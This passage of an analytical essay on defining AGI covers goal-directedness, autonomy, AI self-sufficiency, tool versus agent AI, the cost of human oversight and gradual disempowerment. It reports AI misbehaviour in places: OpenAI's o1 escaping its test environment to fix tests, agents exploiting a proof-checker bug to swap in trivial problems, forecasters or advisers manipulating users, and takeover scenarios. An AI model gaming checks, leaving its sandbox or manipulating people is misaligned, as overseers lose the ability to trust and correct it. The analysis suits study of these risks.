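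However, the reward comes from outside the agent, so a high score is not evidence that a system has goals of its own. A brilliant planner that pursued its own aim instead of the reward would score badly. The formula also doesn't distinguish supervised systems from unsupervised ones. Legg and Hutter allow π to be anything, even a person pressing buttons on a keyboard, so an AI model and an analyst who approves its every step could count together as one agent. Nor does the formula measure self-sufficiency, because the environment supplies whatever the agent needs to keep running.

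Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present the formula as a definition and planned to look later for a practical test that approximates it. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, or more exactly on a "reference machine". Legg and Hutter argue that switching between reasonable machines adds at most a small constant to the length. But the weights are exponential, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of machine "highly nontrivial".

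The idea is still influential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin, et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. The idea is most useful as an account of what more intelligence would mean, but it can't settle whether a particular product has reached a given threshold.

### Testing for goal-directedness

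To use Legg and Hutter's formula, we must already know what the agent is and which outcomes count as success. With a real system, we first have to work out whether it is pursuing an outcome at all. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test. Roughly, a system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change how it behaves.

A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe also produces a definite outcome, but the rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The difference appears only when we change the situation, because someone who looked only at what each of them does might conclude that both were working towards something.

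Kenton and colleagues work through an example in which a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of reaching the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, the chance is 30%.

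An experimenter then changes the set-up so that the cheese is usually on the left, and repeats the game until the mouse has had time to learn. A mouse that wants cheese switches to going left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed on the right but the ice made it slip three times out of four. The experimenter can infer that the mouse is making a decision, and that its goal is the cheese, by making many such changes and recording which ones alter its behaviour. The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change. If the experimenter moves the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, the mouse's failure to respond doesn't show whether it was pursuing the cheese.

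Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where we draw its boundary. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold, so it fails the test of adapting when its actions have different effects. But if the designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Kenton and colleagues treat AI trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) similarly. The training process is an agent because it would produce different behaviour if actions had different effects, but the finished program generally isn't, since its behaviour no longer adapts.

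This last conclusion may not hold for AI systems that can read and reason about their situation. Kenton and colleagues note that people pass the test easily, partly because we can tell them what has changed. If a language model is told that a button now deletes files instead of saving them, and it stops pressing the button, it has adapted without retraining, so it too seems to pass, at least in that situation.

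The test can also reveal goal-directed influence that a designer tried to avoid. Some researchers worried that a video recommendation system might push people towards extreme views, because extreme views make clicks easier to predict. They proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change the user. But developers often build such a model from past clicks. If people had reacted differently to recommendations, both the model and the system's behaviour would be different. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, on this interpretation, the system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

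The test is hard to apply to a real system because it relies on separating ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as how slippery the ice is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes something a mechanism. Their procedure finds an agent when the mouse is described with mechanism variables, but not when the same mouse is described without them. The paper also calls their method theoretical rather than practical. I would keep the underlying question even without the formal procedure, since an evaluator can still change what an action achieves and watch whether the system changes course.

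### Whose goals?

A system can pass the causal test while pursuing a goal someone else gave it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) separate the choice of goals from the choice of means. They gave about 160 people in the UK and US one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. In the first, the user tells the system to make money by hacking. In the second, the user only tells it to make money, and it decides to hack. In the third, the system also sets the goal, because it concludes that money would increase its influence over society.

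Participants rated the blame of the user and the AI from 0 to 100:

| Who chose the goal and the means? | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose both | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI the means | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both | 49 | 73 |

People shifted blame to the AI once it chose the means, but letting it choose the goal as well made little difference. The cases were imaginary, so the results are evidence about people's intuitions, not about how AI behaves. But the intuition has some merit, because an instruction like "make money" leaves so much open that whoever chooses the means makes most of the decisions that matter. A system with a vague enough instruction and enough time sets many smaller goals for itself, even if a person set the first one.

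In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) builds autonomy into his definition of AGI. He takes the letters to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He defines full AGI as having all three at or above the level of top human experts. He wrote that systems at the time might be very capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or autonomous but limited in scope.

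Aguirre acknowledges that this standard is very demanding, since no single person is an expert at everything. He also defines weaker grades. A "human-competitive" system performs a range of tasks at an average human level, and an "expert-competitive" one performs most tasks at expert level with "significant but limited autonomy". Full AGI needs no help or oversight, and could run a company or do any job that people do mainly by computer or phone.

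Full AGI in this sense would therefore meet an economic definition that leaves out manual work. Aguirre believes the combination of all three properties is what would let AI replace people wholesale, and that society could get much of the benefit from capable tools that lack this combination. If he is right about replacement, economic and autonomy-based definitions should classify systems that replace most workers the same way, even if they classify weaker systems differently.

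Aguirre doesn't require AGI to choose its own goals. He treats that as a separate question, with systems ranging from obedient to "sovereign", meaning that they mainly follow their own goals. But he thinks sovereignty and autonomy tend to go together, and that obedience is in tension with autonomy. This seems too strong as a conceptual claim, since a builder can work unsupervised for months on a house that somebody else wants. It is more convincing as a practical warning, because instructions never cover everything. The longer a system works without asking, the more often it must decide what its instructions imply, and the harder it becomes to check that it is still pursuing the goal it was given.

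Aguirre dismisses the claim that AI can't have goals of its own as "absolute nonsense". He says it is easy to produce examples of a system developing goals that nobody gave it. He adds that developers train such behaviour out of popular models but could just as easily train it in. If he is right, whether a system has its own goals depends on its training as well as its capability.

### Surviving without people

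In a January 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a milestone based on self-sufficiency. She was responding to a claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already basically AGI. She disagreed, noting that it couldn't yet manage a profitable vending machine, but she didn't find the argument very interesting because the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down".

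She suggested looking instead for a "completely self-sufficient AI population", a set of AI systems, chips, robots, factories and power plants that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the systems might multiply by making their software more efficient, so more copies fit on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power stations. They would also have to replace scarce materials and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which would require new science.

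Cotra's milestone requires that machines actually be deployed, whereas Nilsson required only that they be able to do people's jobs. If AI could run every power station but people still did the maintenance, the AI population might not survive if those people died, so the milestone might not be met. Cotra considers the deployment requirement an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their operations within a couple of years of being able to, and says that anyone who doubts this has an important disagreement with her about the future.

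She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy themselves too. But she warns against waiting for the milestone before taking precautions, because AI might seize control while still relying on people for physical work, or manipulate people into building what it needs.

Self-sufficiency overlaps only partly with the economic definition. A self-sufficient population of AI systems would have to do all the mining, manufacturing and construction that supports AI, but it wouldn't have to provide haircuts or legal advice, because no people would be left to need them. The self-sufficiency definition also doesn't mention goals. The systems could in principle keep themselves going by following standing orders, although inventing replacements for scarce materials would in practice take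 a great deal of goal-directed work.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In a discussion with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics, gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

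Lee's main objection concerns robots. Human hands have many touch sensors and can pick up fragile things without crushing them, which current robots do poorly. Human bodies also last for decades and heal, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week isn't worth buying. He noted that Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels, worked well when he saw them six years earlier but still aren't everywhere. Even after someone builds a humanoid robot with all the necessary abilities, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the hundred million or billion needed.

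Cotra replied that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and that their "brains" are the main reason they aren't very useful. If better AI can operate existing robot bodies, the remaining question is how fast production grows. She also thinks AI might bypass robots by inventing small, self-replicating machines that resemble living cells. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way to do something like this, but he thinks it could take decades.

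They also disagreed about tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how of skilled workers. Lee suggested that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answered that companies will have trained AI to do much of this work before then, because doing so is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee was unsure how profitable it would be, since he suspected chip makers had already automated most of their routine tasks.

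Much of the disagreement between Lee and Cotra is about the last few per cent of the work. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot or crawling under a floor to connect a cable. This could make companies very productive and still leave AI unable to survive without people, because the remaining tasks are scattered all over the world. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these tasks at about the same time, as language models did with many kinds of writing and coding.

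Lee's point about repair costs is stronger as a forecast of what companies will buy than as a limit on what AI could do. A surviving AI population wouldn't need to make a profit, only to build and repair robots faster than they broke. But repair costs would still matter, because the population would have to start with the machines that companies had already bought.

Nobody can test self-sufficiency directly, and Cotra expects a period when it will be unclear whether AI still needs the few people involved. She would like researchers to estimate how many people the current AI population depends on, which she guesses is tens of millions, and track how that number falls. Cotra and Lee both expect that AI will be able to sustain itself by directing human labourers through cameras and earpieces before it can do without them entirely. Cotra thinks it plausible that a few thousand people would eventually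 be enough, while Lee thinks it would take far more. If Cotra is right, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could sustain a hostile AI population long before it was fully self-sufficient.

Over the next two or three years, Lee and Cotra will both watch the number and quality of humanoid robots. Lee would move his forecast earlier if cheap, reliable robots spread quickly, even if their hands worked poorly. Cotra would move hers later if general-purpose robotics stagnated or if automation stopped spreading through the industries that AI depends on.

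### Making a million dollars

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in 2023 that combines an economic result with autonomy. An AI system passes if it can make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. To do this, it would have to find a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run a marketing campaign. People could still open the bank account, sign documents and approve some steps. Suleyman regarded the ability to pass as a stage on the way to AGI.

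The test mainly measures goal-directedness. The system must keep working towards one outcome through months of obstacles, but a person chooses the outcome, and people keep the computers running. The test allows some human supervision, which is reasonable because, as Feng and colleagues point out, an agent that can earn revenue alone and one that needs only a simple approval from its user pose similar risks.

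This economic test is much narrower than Nilsson's. A system that was excellent at online retail and useless at everything else could pass. The result also depends on competitors. The first system to find a neglected product might pass, while a better one might fail a few years later because every other seller is using AI too. An examiner would also need to check how the system made its money. In Carro and Lagnado's second story, an AI given almost the same instruction carried it out by robbing banks.

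## Can AI replace most human work without pursuing goals of its own?

Economic definitions of AGI include the imagined bureau, which does almost every kind of work on request and stops once it has delivered, but autonomy-based definitions exclude it. This disagreement matters in practice only if someone could build such a system, and if it would keep working this way once firms were competing to get the most out of it.

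Nobody has built an AI that can replace most human work, so the evidence on whether it would need goals of its own is indirect. Some researchers argue that engineers can divide human work into bounded tasks and automate each of them. Others accept that AI could be highly capable without goals, but expect firms to give it more and more freedom because supervision is expensive.

### A workforce of services

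In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler works out in detail a design for something like the bureau, which he calls "comprehensive AI services". It is a large collection of AI systems, each of which does a particular kind of task for a person or another program. Together the systems could do anything people can do, but no single system has to be good at everything or have any aim beyond its current task.

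Drexler's clearest example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another, and then stops. To beat the best human translators, it might need a lot of knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, since nobody can translate a chemistry textbook well without understanding it. Drexler argues that this knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour. If developers optimise the system for quality and for using little computing power, they penalise any computation that doesn't improve the translation, including making plans about the world.

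Translation is an unusually well-defined job, though, and a bureau would also have to take on work that nobody had thought of when its developers built it. Drexler answers that developing a new service is itself a service. Suppose a hospital wants a better way to schedule its operating theatres. One system asks the staff what they need, another designs a scheduling program, and a third tests it on last year's records. The resulting program only schedules operations, and none of the systems that built it had to change itself. If this works for any request, the collection of systems meets even the demanding kind of economic definition, which covers whatever work people might turn to next.

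The ability to perform can be separated from the ability to learn, even though the two go together in people. Drexler asks us to imagine an expert who can no longer form long-term memories because of a drug. The expert might still solve difficult problems brilliantly, and we would still call them intelligent. AI developers routinely separate the two abilities. They train a system, release a fixed version, and later replace it with one that has learned from the experience of many copies. A fixed version is easier to test than a system that keeps changing.

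Drexler also applies the idea to AI research, arguing that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks involved in that research, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips. These tasks are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that machines better than people at designing machines would cause an "intelligence explosion", which many later writers pictured as a single agent rewriting its own code. Drexler thinks no such agent is necessary. Building one with all the skills would be harder, and he sees no advantage in it.

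He supports this with work from 2017 in which programs searched for better neural network designs and training methods. He acknowledges that people still had to define what the programs searched through, so the work is weak evidence for full automation. But it shows that AI can speed up AI research without being an agent in any interesting sense.

Drexler expects people to want systems that plan and act in the world, and the services he describes include "stable, task-oriented AI agents". He denies only that anyone needs an agent with open-ended goals that keeps transforming itself. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes his later statement that he did not mean to disregard concerns about agents, since "their importance is assumed, not debated".

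Developments since 2019 only partly fit Drexler's picture. Companies now use one broad model for translation, programming and many other tasks, instead of a separate system for each. Aguirre notes that the major companies informally called 2025 the "year of the agent". But an agent that books a trip and then stops is still a bounded service by Drexler's standard. Agents that work for months on something nobody has fully specified are harder to classify.

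### Tool AI and Scientist AI

"Tool AI" is an older term than Drexler's. The grant-maker Holden Karnofsky explained it with Google Maps, in a passage that Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver can take it or ask for another. Karnofsky pointed out that tools and agents can both start by calculating which action would best achieve some result. A tool then reports the calculation, while an agent carries out the action. Where programmers can separate calculating from acting, they can choose which kind of system to have. This is reassuring, but it also means that someone could turn a very capable tool into an agent with a small change.

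Aguirre uses the term for AI that lacks at least one of his three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he considers AI with only one property the least worrying. His examples are an auction bidding bot, which is autonomous, a small language model, which is general, and AlphaGo, which is highly capable in one domain. AI with two properties is more useful and needs more care. He would also let engineers combine components into a system that is both general and capable, as long as no component comes close to AGI and people can follow what the whole system is doing.

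He sets two conditions for human control. People must make the important decisions, and any autonomous part must come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. He defines a guarantee as a probability of failure and a reason to believe that number, which engineers already provide in other fields where failures kill people. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Such proofs are currently possible only for short programs and simple properties, so nobody can offer one for a large AI model.

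Aguirre's tools would replace people less completely than Drexler's services could. He wants to give biologists and physicists better instruments, and says we don't need an AI nuclear physicist because we already have nuclear physicists. He accepts that some cures would arrive later as a result. He expects Tool AI to eliminate far fewer whole jobs than AGI would, but still to cause "huge labor displacement" over a period of years. A world of Tool AI might therefore meet an economic definition of AGI that counts tasks but not one that counts whole jobs.

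The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed "Scientist AI". Genewein and colleagues describe it as a system that would explain observations and model the world without acting to influence it, or would at least be much less goal-directed than an agent. It resembles an "oracle", an AI that answers questions, possibly better than any person could, without pursuing goals of its own.

A Scientist AI could do much of the thinking in paid work, such as working out which disease best explains a patient's symptoms or which bridge design is likely to fail. But most jobs also involve acting on the answers. If people do that part, much human labour remains. If other programs do it, the combined system acts on the world even though the Scientist AI does not. The proposal therefore supports the claim that AI can be intelligent without goals more strongly than the claim that it can replace most workers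 without them.

Genewein and colleagues also mention "myopic" AI, which optimises only for short-term results. Gathering resources or avoiding shutdown mostly pays off later, so a system that ignores long-term results has less reason to do either. Such a system is better suited to a night's cleaning than to a construction project, where a decision about the foundations may cause problems three years later.

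### Why agents might win

Gwern thinks tools will lose to agents for two reasons. The first is that customers want results. Someone who asks for directions wants to reach their destination without driving, and someone who asks which share to buy wants the profit. A firm that sells the result has an advantage over one that sells advice on how to get it.

People also slow the work down, and may eventually make it worse. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs during a game. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

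Unlike chess, much paid work has no agreed result. An architect's client may not know that they dislike open-plan kitchens until they see a drawing of one. In such cases the person supplies information that the AI could not have had, as well as catching its mistakes. Drexler similarly says that human guidance is an inherent part of developing an application, because it shows the developer what people want.

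The other reason, according to Gwern, is that agents will be more intelligent. A system learns more from the same data if it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each one, and what experiment to run next. A medical trial that researchers can stop as soon as the evidence is clear, for example, may need only a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial needs. Gwern also argues that an agent can match any tool, because it can choose to only answer questions, and can do better whenever acting helps. He adds that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

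The proof compares what the two kinds of system could achieve, but not how hard they are to test or how badly they might fail. Gwern also defines "action" broadly enough to include a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine. A translation system that spends longer on difficult sentences makes similar choices, but it still stops when the translation is done. Much of his evidence is therefore compatible with Drexler's services. It counts more strongly against them when learning depends on a long series of experiments in the world, because someone has to keep deciding what to try next.

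*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that engineers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because AI becomes more driven and more like an agent as developers train it to be effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests.

Drexler and his critics therefore make opposite predictions about optimisation. He expects it to remove everything that doesn't serve the task. That seems right for translation, since a translation system gains nothing by leaving its test environment. But o1's escape helped it complete its task. Training that rewards only the result would remove pointless scheming but could well reinforce scheming that improves the result. Whether a service stays within its bounds then depends on how easily it could score better by crossing them, and on whether its developers would notice.

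### The ten-minute check

Firms could face strong pressure to drop human supervision because it limits how much AI can speed up work. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes. An AI system can do it instead, but a person needs 10 minutes to check the result. However fast the AI becomes, each job still takes at least 10 minutes, so the work can go at most six times as fast as before unless the firm drops the check.

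| Time the AI takes | Time including the check | Gain with the check | Gain without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 3 times | 6 times |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 5.5 times | 60 times |
| 6 seconds | 10.1 minutes | 5.9 times | 600 times |

The faster the AI works, the more speed the firm gains by dropping the check. When the AI takes 10 minutes, dropping the check doubles the firm's speed. When it takes 6 seconds, dropping the check makes the firm about a hundred times faster. The sixfold limit is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps left unchanged limit the gain from speeding up the others. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay, speeding up the rest of the process can never make trading more than twice as fast.

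But a firm also cares about the cost of errors. Suppose the checker earns $60 an hour, so a ten-minute check costs $10, and catches a serious error in one job out of a hundred. If an error costs the firm $500, the check saves $5 on average and isn't worth paying for. If an error costs $5,000, the check saves $50 on average and the firm should keep it. The firm might still drop it if most of the $5,000 fell on other people. Laws that make firms pay for the harm they cause can therefore preserve supervision that competition would otherwise remove.

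Firms can also reduce the time people spend on supervision. If they check one job in ten, the average falls to one minute per job and the limit rises from sixfold to sixtyfold. They can also have a second AI do the checking. Drexler recommends this as a way to strengthen human oversight, but it does so only if people still review what the second AI finds.

Drexler argues that the pressure to hand decisions to AI is weakest where doing so would be most dangerous. In markets and battles, people may hand over tactical decisions because reaction time matters. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, but speed matters less, so people can evaluate the AI's advice before acting on it. If a shipping company makes ten strategic decisions a year and its directors spend two days on each, that takes 20 days, during which the ships keep moving. The company loses little by leaving those decisions to its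 directors, unless the AI's judgement is so much better that their interference only does harm, as human players' interference eventually did in advanced chess.

Drexler thinks AI research can also be both fast and supervised. He believes basic research, which produces better algorithms, can be safe with relatively little guidance. People would focus their supervision on the applications that developers build from those algorithms, which are outside the fast part of the process. This relies on a clear boundary between research and application, which is less clear if the research systems are capable agents with access to computers and money.

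Genewein and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They agree with Drexler that a system could in theory have superhuman ability without being an agent. But they see constant pressure to do without human feedback, because it is slow and expensive, and they expect the AI systems with the greatest impact to be fully autonomous. They don't estimate how strong this pressure is compared with liability, regulation or customers' caution. Gwern too says these could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

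A system doesn't gain a goal of its own when people stop checking it. But Genewein and colleagues warn that a system with fewer corrections relies more on its own internal objectives, which may lead it to act in ways nobody intended.

### When many orders become one

Besides supervising the work, people have to spend time ordering it. If a block of flats requires 2,000 separate pieces of work and a person needs 15 minutes to specify each one, writing the instructions takes 500 hours. A property developer would much rather say "build a block of flats" and let an AI system order the individual pieces of work.

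Drexler's design allows this, since some of his services coordinate others, but the combined system begins to resemble the founder. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the coordinating service finds another, and if the ground turns out to be too soft, it orders a new design. The combined system would pass the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, because it changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. It behaves as if it has a plan for the building, even though the bricklaying robot has none.

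Drexler argues that a collection of services is not equivalent to a single agent that maximises something. Each service has a limited task, and a task with a limited time horizon gives a system little reason to preserve itself or acquire resources. He accepts that organisations may develop these aims even when their parts don't have them, and he asks for research on how competition might lead seemingly goalless systems to behave strategically. He therefore leaves open whether a large enough collection of services would stay free of goals.

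Unlike a building project, an order such as "Run my freight company profitably until I tell you otherwise" has no set end, and a system that carries it out is effectively doing the founder's job. Much valuable work is similarly open-ended, including running hospitals, schools and power grids. To keep such work bounded, people would have to renew the order regularly and review what had happened in between, which would bring back the effort of checking.

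A tool AI might even recommend becoming an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes someone asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, and possibly the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. The tool could suggest this without any desire for freedom, because it is the correct answer to the question. The owner could refuse, but would then have to settle for a worse plan.

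Services might also cooperate in ways nobody asked for. Drexler argues that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and others that offers some support for both views. A group of AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent discovered a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. The trick spread to other agents. But several agents objected without being told to, tried to alert the organisers, and eventually staged a boycott.

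Paglieri and his co-authors believe the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters. This supports Drexler's view that designers can make collusion difficult, but only if they plan for it. The agents in the experiment could freely share what they had learned, whereas Drexler would restrict what each service knows and whom it can contact. Those restrictions would also make it harder for the services to coordinate their work.

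### An answer is also an action

Even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because people act on its answers. If a trusted forecasting system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Gwern makes the same point about Google Maps, which only suggests routes, but so many drivers follow them that traffic changes, sometimes for the worse.

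Genewein and colleagues conclude that a question-answering system in a world that persists over time is still an agent, whose actions are text. It has less control and fewer ways to act than a robot, but it is part of the world it describes. They add that a system whose only aim is to reduce its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the future more predictable. It could do so by influencing events or by encouraging users to ask easier questions.

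How serious this is depends on how the system is trained. If it learns only from historical records, it can't improve its score by changing what happens next. The incentive can return if developers keep retraining it on events that its earlier answers influenced, as with the video recommender that learns from clicks it helped to produce. A developer who wants a harmless oracle therefore has to monitor where the training data comes from as well as what the system can do.

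Drexler suggests that developers can reduce manipulation by AI advisers if they reward advice for how well it would work if followed, and give no reward for getting the client to follow it. An adviser trained this way gains nothing by exaggerating or flattering. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems with "perversely appealing messages". Customers may prefer an adviser that flatters them, and the market would then select for the manipulation that developers tried to prevent.

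### Would obedient AI be safe?

Suppose engineers solve all these problems, and AI does most human work without pursuing goals of its own. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could still lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons that institutions serve people. People deliberately influence institutions by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so businesses mostly depend on people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues believe this dependence may matter more than elections, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

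The reasoning draws partly on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live off oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens. They can pay for the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public, and they tend to be less responsive to it.

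AI could have the same effect. In an invented example, a government collects $100 billion a year, $60 billion of it from taxes on wages. A policy that makes workers 10% less productive, such as closing colleges, costs it roughly $6 billion a year. After AI takes over most work, taxes on wages bring in $2 billion and taxes on AI companies supply the rest. Closing the colleges now costs about $0.2 billion a year, so the government has much less financial reason to keep them open, though its ministers may be as kind as before.

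Governments are also restrained by knowing that police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues fear that automated security forces would remove this restraint, and that better surveillance would let a government stop protests before they grew. As with Gubrud's war machines, the problem is that the systems obey, so an autonomy-based definition would not classify them as especially dangerous.

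People might try to use one institution to restrain another. If AI leaves people without wages, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the government, because citizens would then depend on it for their living while it no longer depended on them for revenue. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

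They distinguish two outcomes. In "relative disempowerment", people are comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in what happens. This fits Restrepo's result that labour's share of income can fall towards zero without total wages falling. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Restrepo's wage result doesn't hold when land is scarce, so the two accounts are compatible.

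Parts of *Gradual Disempowerment* assume more autonomy than a bureau has. Kulveit and colleagues sometimes describe AI systems that make most economic decisions or effectively own themselves, and a bureau that stops after every order would do neither. But their claim about taxes and soldiers requires only that AI can replace people. The people who own a bureau or give it orders would keep their influence, at least at first, while everyone else lost theirs. Humanity as a whole would lose control only if competition also pushed the owners to delegate their own decisions, a step Drexler doubts.

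### Who gives the orders?

Aguirre considers concentrated power a serious risk even if nobody builds AGI. A few companies might control the most useful AI, or governments might use it to stay in power. Obedient AI makes this worse in one respect, because a ruler who can use it in place of officials and soldiers doesn't have to persuade people to carry out orders.

It also makes misuse easier. In the Keep the Future Human chapter, Aguirre considers someone who wants to make a new chemical weapon. Today that person would have to find the money, hire a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable AI tool would give a much wider range of people skilled help that follows their instructions. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but once they release it for anyone to modify, users can usually undo that training.

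Keeping powerful models in a few hands limits misuse but concentrates power, while releasing them openly spreads both control and the ability to do harm. Aguirre tries to avoid this choice with proposals that include public and non-profit AI developers, assistants legally required to put their users first, and a national fund that owns part of the AI companies and pays dividends to citizens.

The fund is open to Kulveit and colleagues' objection that citizens would depend on whoever ran it. That dependence would not necessarily end democracy. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, although it still taxes its citizens and needs them to work. A country that set up strong rights to the fund's income before its workers lost their bargaining power would probably be better off than one that tried afterwards.

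Drexler also expects many risks from services, including criminals and other bad actors, disruptive uses, addictive products, and the possibility that services will help someone build a dangerous agent. He mainly hopes that highly capable services will come first, because he thinks the world could then use them to build strong defences against a later agent with bad aims. This is plausible for computer security, where defenders can search for flaws too. These defences offer less protection against the people who already control the services.

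### Would people let it happen?

The sociological objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would notice and fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for treating technology as a force that society can only absorb. He says both accounts include only feedback that makes the danger worse. Real societies also produce feedback that slows developments, because people form movements, make demands and change their minds.

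Jedlička draws on the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door. An invention makes something possible, but people decide whether to use it. Their choice depends on how they interpret the invention as well as on its measurable effects. Jedlička therefore expects the future to follow more than one path. Some countries might adopt AI quickly and others slowly, and a trend that looked steady might reverse after a political conflict.

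He also proposes the idea of a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, before the AI arrives. For example, workers who expect to lose their jobs in five years may strike or vote for a ban now. The idea is a useful correction to any forecast that assumes current trends will continue. It isn't very comforting, though, because a major social conflict over AI could also do great harm.

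The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would coordinate to stop the process. They answer that the pressures on companies, governments and culture reinforce one another, and that institutions that resist will lose out to those that don't. Jedlička is right that they say much more about why resistance would fail than about the forms it might take. Genewein and colleagues give evidence for both views. Surveys show wide public support for regulating AI even if that delays its benefits, and a visible accident could lead to much stricter rules. But they also think rivalry between countries might override such rules, since a country that holds back risks losing ground to one that doesn't.

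The timing of public objections probably matters more than whether people object. Strikes and tax revolts work while employers need the workers and governments need the tax. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions respond to the public, pressure will be most effective before AI has replaced most workers, when the danger is also hardest to see because the economy is growing and many people are better off. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the danger with figures that few people now collect, such as AI's share of GDP, separate from the shares of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

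## Can AI be dangerous before it can replace most human work?

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose control because AI takes over their work, so an economic definition of AGI would at least register the danger. Other possible catastrophes have little to do with employment. An AI system might seize power, help someone build a weapon, or persuade a government to drop its precautions. Anyone who defines AGI economically, and plans to take such dangers seriously once AGI arrives, is using the definition as an alarm. It works as an alarm only under two conditions:

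- *The ability condition*: an AI that can cause a catastrophe must already have the abilities that most jobs require.
- *The adoption condition*: firms must put AI to work nearly as fast as it becomes capable, so that its abilities show up in wages, employment and growth.

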